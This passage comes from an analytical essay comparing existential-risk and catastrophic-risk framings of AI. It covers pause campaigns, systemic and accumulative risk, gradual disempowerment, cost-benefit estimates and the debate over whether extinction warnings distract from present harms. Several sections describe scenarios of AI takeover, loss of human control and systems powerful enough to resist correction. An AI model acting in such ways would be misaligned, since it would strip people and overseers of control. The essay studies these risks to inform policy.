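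They also want policy proposals to go through deliberative assemblies and win the approval of a wider group of citizens, who will bear the risk. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups of problem-solvers were more accurate than less diverse groups with better individual members. They expect voters to block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. One forum commenter complained that the critics ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a real gap, although citizens' assemblies on climate change have backed far-reaching policies that will mostly benefit people not yet born.

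### How the field responded

Cremer and Kemp say *Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose as likely sceptics. They report losing friends, collaborators and mentors, and say some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They didn't know whether that fear was justified. In the comments on the *Democratising Risk* post, MacAskill offered to help fund critical work, and several funders said criticism of this kind would not count against anyone. But researchers who expect to be punished may keep quiet whatever the funders intend.

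Other commenters thought many moral views would lead to similar priorities. One imagined a person with no interest in transhumanism, who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years and values future generations at 1% of the present one. The commenter expected this person to make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

The arithmetic supports this only in part. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for a hundred years each, 100,000 years will contain 8 trillion lives. At 1% each, they count for 80 billion, or ten times the number of people alive today, which is a strong reason to prevent extinction. But cutting the risk by 1 in 100 million, which Bostrom values at 100 million lives, would be worth only about 880 lives to this person, counting those alive today. Bostrom and this person would therefore agree that preventing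 extinction deserves serious effort, but not that it outranks nearly everything else.

Another commenter said that most modern work on longtermism doesn't rely on techno-utopian assumptions. Bibliometric data partly support both sides. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues, including Kemp, searched a database for documents that mention either global catastrophic or existential risk and found 3,437. The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and spread from philosophy into pandemics, food security and other subjects. Yet most of the newer research still links back to the founding texts, probably for their definitions, and most of it comes from the United States and Britain. Citations can't show what researchers believe, but they suggest that the techno-utopian approach now influences the field's vocabulary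 more than its daily work.

### Did fear of extinction rule out stopping AI?

Cremer and Kemp made one charge that later events can test, which is that people who take the techno-utopian approach rarely consider stopping a dangerous technology. In their account, *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest risk but recommends research on aligning it rather than a moratorium. They trace this partly to a belief that technological progress is unstoppable, and partly to Bostrom's definition, under which a permanent failure to advance is itself an existential catastrophe.

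This was a fair description of 2021, though overstated, since one forum commenter had regularly seen proposals to stop or regulate AI. But a year later, in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace was still urging people who feared AI to take the option seriously.

After that, calls to stop came largely from people worried about existential risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a transhumanist and one of the first people to work on AI alignment, replied in *Time* that this was too little and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The campaign group PauseAI started the same year. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence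 until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The requirement for public support is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for.

The existential frame therefore doesn't prevent anyone from wanting to stop AI, and fear of extinction has been a main reason for trying. The critics are closer to right about a permanent ban, because someone who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk can support a pause of decades but has to count giving up advanced technology for ever as a catastrophe. Their criticism also fits some AI companies quite well, since founders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and built frontier systems anyway.

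### Torres's case against longtermism

The philosopher Émile Torres published on existential risk before becoming one of longtermism's harshest critics, and worked with Kemp and Cremer on an early draft of *Democratising Risk*. Cremer says the three separated because they wanted a different tone and different content. Torres argues that if the future could hold 10^52 lives, almost any harm to living people looks trivial beside a slightly better chance of reaching that future, so a powerful believer could justify atrocities. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also traced the pursuit of human-level AI back to eugenics. But a view with ugly origins can still be true, and MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that concern for the future doesn't justify violating people's rights. That answers the argument about atrocities for longtermists who accept such limits. A strict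 total utilitarian can treat them only as useful rules, to be broken when the stakes are high enough, and Torres argues that the possible size of the future always makes the stakes that high.

### Risk as more than a hazard

Some critics focus less on the values behind the existential frame than on its account of how disasters happen. Early researchers studied hazards such as nuclear war or dangerous AI one at a time. As Jehn and colleagues recount, later writers borrowed from disaster research and divided risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response.

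Suppose an AI system attacks electricity grids. The attack is the hazard. Exposure is how many people depend on the grids it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when the power fails, which depends on factors like backup generators. Response is what people do next, which can make matters worse, as when a government retaliates against the wrong country. An analyst who looks only at the hazard will think mostly about the AI system and overlook other ways to reduce the harm, such as installing backup generators.

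Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas made an early case for this approach in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that dull processes could lead to an existential catastrophe, even if nobody would list any of them as an existential risk on its own. They treated misaligned AI as one of the field's familiar hazards and asked what makes societies susceptible to hazards in general. They were still concerned with existential outcomes.

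CSER has since tried to connect the study of global catastrophes with the study of systemic risk. Researchers in the first field have paid little attention to systemic risk, and those in the second rarely consider the worst cases. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Constantin Arnscheidt, a researcher at the centre, and colleagues set out a joint framework in which hazards interact with vulnerabilities and the global system can amplify the damage. In 2021, for example, a single ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The framework also includes "latent risk", which present actions create but which becomes active only in some later state of the world. MacAskill's worry about coal is an example, since the shortage would matter only after a collapse.

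The critics think vulnerability is rising because the world is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall.

AI appears at several points in this framework. It is a hazard that arises inside the global system, because a handful of companies are racing to build it under commercial and political pressure. Economic upheaval or worsened biological and nuclear dangers could amplify its effects into catastrophe well before AI matches human intelligence. As farming comes to rely on AI, the food supply becomes more vulnerable to its failure. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the 10% death toll as a rough guide to what counts as a GCR, and treat existential risk as a subcategory of GCR.

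This approach gives governments more to work on, including spare infrastructure and a wider range of crops. It doesn't estimate how likely any disaster is, and its proponents warn that it isn't a complete causal model. It also seems better suited to accidents than to an intelligent opponent. Unlike a volcano, a hostile AI system might look for the weakest part of the grid, and could move on to the next weakness once people had repaired the first.

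Scholars of polycrisis take a similar approach. Michael Lawrence and others at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, define a global polycrisis as a causal entanglement of crises that "significantly degrade[s] humanity's prospects". "Prospects" is close in meaning to Ord's "potential" and just as hard to measure. These researchers distinguish slow-building stresses from the sudden triggers that turn them into crises. In *Global systemic stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) focus on the stresses as the drivers of polycrisis. In these terms, the spread of AI through labour markets would be a stress, and the sudden failure of a widely used AI system would be a trigger. Researchers in this field have so far paid little attention to AI. Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that, with few exceptions, studies of how global risks emerge contain little about any hazard other than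 climate change.

### Slow routes to an existential end

AI can contribute to a systemic failure even when every AI system works as designed. Grey and Segerie compare this to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many institutions made choices that were reasonable individually but together threatened the financial system. Rules that only require models to be assessed one at a time could miss such a failure. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) gives the example of a family of models that each fall below a company's threshold for catastrophic risk but together exceed it.

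In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) uses this kind of analysis to describe a second path to existential catastrophe. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or ruins humanity's potential. Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event by definition. In accumulative AI risk, the second path, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

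Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices give criminals a way into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting and resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms was existential, and in a healthier society the blackout might not have been either.

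One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. This explains why a collapse would spread but not why it would be permanent, and a collapse that isn't permanent is a GCR, not an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh leaves room for this by allowing a weaker version, accumulative *catastrophic* risk. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that accepting the complexity will lead to better monitoring. But monitors need to know what level of harm is dangerous, and the paper leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

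Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers at Berkeley, had earlier classified large-scale AI risks by who is responsible. In their 2023 paper *TASRA* they asked whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they mean to cause it. This produces six types:

| Type | How the harm arises |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many people build or use the technology, and nobody in particular is accountable |
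| Bigger than expected | The makers did not foresee such a large effect |
| Worse than expected | The makers wanted a large effect and thought it would be good |
| Wilful indifference | The makers knowingly allow harm as a side effect of profit or influence |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals use AI to do harm |
| State weaponization | Governments use AI in war or repression |

Diffusion of responsibility is the systemic case. In one of their stories, companies automate their management and then their production, until they trade mainly with each other and no longer need people. Each step is profitable, and no single company is to blame. Eventually the machines use up resources that only humans need, such as drinkable water, and this entirely systemic process ends in human extinction.

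*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains more fully how people might lose control. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human beings. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people leverage even where their votes count for little. As AI takes over this work, that leverage disappears. A government that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil states. People's loss of influence in one area then leads to losses in others, since rich AI-run companies can pay for lobbying and shape public opinion. No AI system has to seize power or even disobey for this to happen, and they think the result could be permanent.

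Norway is a counterexample among oil states. It has vast oil revenues and remains a democracy, apparently because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. People might likewise protect themselves by securing their political rights and their share of ownership in law before they lose their economic leverage. They could also ask AI advisers to warn them of what was happening. The paper's argument suggests a reply, that competition would punish any company or country that accepted higher costs to keep people in charge. The disagreement depends on how strong that pressure would be, and so far the evidence is mostly historical analogies.

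Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment a systemic existential risk, which is a reasonable term. The process is slow and undirected, but it could end in a permanent loss of control that death-based definitions of GCR don't cover.

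## Does the choice of frame change what should be done about AI?

People who disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe may still want governments to fund the same work. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts the longtermist argument but doubts it will motivate many people. In one study Baum cites, people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year. At that rate, saving one life today is worth saving about 2,200 lives in a hundred years.

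### What both frames support

Baum gives two reasons to act that don't depend on concern for the far future. Almost all the identified risk comes from catastrophes that could happen soon, so reducing it protects people alive today. Many precautions also have "co-benefits", which make them worthwhile even if no catastrophe happens. Better public health systems, for example, help against ordinary outbreaks as well as extreme ones.

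Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, applies this reasoning to AI. A safe advanced system could help with other social problems, so people who have never worried about AI risk might still want developers to make it safe. Governments could also regulate AI together with other new technologies that already concern the public. But giving up AI altogether would mean losing its benefits, and Baum thinks that sometimes only concern for the far future could justify such a large sacrifice.

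The co-benefits of AI safety are limited. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the faults that customers notice, but less reason to look for faults that would appear only once a system was powerful enough to resist correction.

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, make the simpler argument that the risk from AI is so high that anyone now alive has reason to want it reduced, whether or not future generations matter. Shulman and Thornley test a similar claim in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules.

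### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they use three of Ord's estimates: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five-ninths of them. The average American's risk of dying in one is therefore about 1.03%, or roughly 1% after allowing for people who will die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

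They propose a programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go on pandemics, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for dangerous pathogens. The nuclear measures include taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. For AI, they propose spending up to $10 billion on governance, alignment and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. That is about 3% of an itemised total of $320 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their initial estimate.

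They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. To value those lives in dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

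The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and the bottom of its range was about $7 million. At $7 million each, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. They discount that benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use:

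$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, and that share alone exceeds the cost. On assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction is an estimate based on judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points, so it would still be worthwhile if the estimate were a third too high. Spending $10 billion on the AI work would be worthwhile with a far smaller reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe, about 1 in 65,000.

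But the 10% for AI is Ord's estimate of *existential* catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley count all of it as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimate would include a permanent loss of control that most people survived, which theirs should exclude. They are more careful with nuclear war, where they use Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war instead of his 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe. The next table shows how their results change if some of Ord's AI catastrophes leave most people alive.

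| Share of AI existential catastrophes that kill 5 billion people | Risk per century | Risk per decade | Average American's risk of death per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 1.85% | 1% |
| Half | 12.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| None | 8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Even in the bottom row, the risk is about four times that of a fatal car accident, so spending on catastrophes in general is still well justified. But the calculation would then justify spending on AI only to stop AI-assisted pandemics. Ord's 10% could also understate the risk of death, because an AI disaster might kill 5 billion people and leave survivors who recover. A government that counts deaths therefore needs its own estimate of how deadly an AI takeover would be, which Ord's figure doesn't provide.

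### Where priorities part

A difference in values can be enough by itself to make two people rank projects differently, and so can a disagreement about probabilities, such as how likely civilization is to recover from a collapse. The table compares the priorities of someone who counts deaths and damage with those of someone who counts lost potential.

| Measure | Priority if deaths and damage count | Priority if lost potential counts | What the difference depends on |
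|---|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and loss of control | High, to prevent takeovers that kill many people | High, even for takeovers with few deaths | Values: whether losing control is itself a great harm |
| Safeguards against AI-assisted pandemics | High for pandemics of every size | High, mainly for those with no recovery | Estimates: how likely recovery is |
| Refuges | Low, because they save few people now alive | High | Values: how much future people matter |
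| Preventing permanent concentration of power | Low, unless loss of freedom counts as damage | High | Both: how bad it would be, and whether it would last |
| Resilient food and power systems | High | Moderate, mainly as an aid to recovery | Estimates: whether shortages could cause permanent collapse |
| AI compared with nuclear war and climate change | More evenly balanced | Strongly towards AI | Both: the weight on present deaths, and the chance of recovery |

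The choice of frame changes how AI compares with nuclear war. On Ord's estimates, an existential catastrophe from AI is a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear war, but only twice as likely as a full-scale nuclear war. If only half of those AI catastrophes would kill billions of people, one that did would be as likely as a full-scale nuclear war.

These ratios aren't enough to set a budget, because a project's value depends on how much risk the next dollar removes. Nuclear war would also leave survivors more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes, and climate change could do the same by worsening conflicts and weakening societies. Climate change is already harming people, which gives anyone who counts present harm a further reason to spend on it.

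Refuges fail an ordinary cost-benefit test but appeal to longtermists, because a small group of survivors might rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund them according to how much citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually.

That willingness might grow if people thought more about the future. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. However, refuges would be less useful against a hostile AI system than in a pandemic or nuclear winter.

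In practice, the two frames differ less over concentrated power, because few people care only about deaths. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) objects that safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk and neglect jobs, inequality and the economic power of a few AI companies. It calls for support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work goes into training data. It also cites Kulveit and colleagues' argument that replacing workers could weaken people's control over society. The same labour policy might therefore appeal both to someone worried about next year's wages and to a longtermist worried about permanent disempowerment.

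People may support alignment research for incompatible reasons. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Under Bostrom's definition, that outcome might not be an existential catastrophe, but for someone who counts human deaths, it would be nearly the worst possible. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

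The frames also imply different limits on spending. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would keep paying for tiny reductions in risk, even if it had to cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could sustain such a policy. They also expect the policy to reduce existential risk only slightly more than one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each new measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce.

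They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

This argument is less convincing for AI, because the most effective measure might also be the most expensive. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the United States could justify paying about $6.5 trillion to slow AI down if doing so cut the risk of global catastrophe this decade by one percentage point. A government that cared only about present people might therefore accept a costly pause if it thought the risk was high enough.

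Someone who frames the danger as global catastrophic risk would have to weigh a pause in AI research against the lives of patients who died waiting for medicines that AI might have helped to develop, and the number of those deaths would grow as the pause went on. A strict longtermist would consider a few decades' delay a negligible loss compared with the future it protects. Values matter much more to how long a pause could reasonably last than to whether to pause at all, which depends largely on estimates of the risk.

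### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk changes what the public worries about. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

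Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same for each group. Across the three experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

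In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened. Reading about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

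Participants saw a few headlines once, so the experiments can't show what years of news coverage would do. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, while legislators with limited time have to choose which to address. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

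Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in which message works.

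There is less direct evidence about budgets and laws. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the distraction argument into four claims about what talk of existential risk does:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.

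They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They suggest that ChatGPT could explain both the surge in investment and the growth in fear. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk.

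Donors also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the best-known statement on extinction risk, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was more than twice its 2021 grant.

These examples show that politicians and donors can attend to both kinds of harm, but not how much more they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some of the examples are also out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, which does deal with catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute.

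### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley calculate that 6.45% of Americans now alive will die of other causes over ten years. Anyone who believes Hubinger's estimate has ample reason for alarm without considering future generations.

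In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry, agrees that at least some people at AI companies sincerely fear human extinction. But Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the companies richer and more powerful, with investors putting in billions more each time. Marcus also thinks the constant attention to extinction has made matters worse while AI is already doing harm.

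Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects claims that companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise their products, distract from present harms or obtain rules that shut out competitors. Alexander notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

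This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Marcus already accepts that many of them are and objects to their effects. He doesn't show, however, that the warnings brought in the money. Better models could have both attracted investors and frightened researchers, much as Swoboda and colleagues suggest ChatGPT did. The survey question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which matters for the choice of frame because the answers don't show how many of the researchers expect AI to kill people and how many expect people to survive but lose control.
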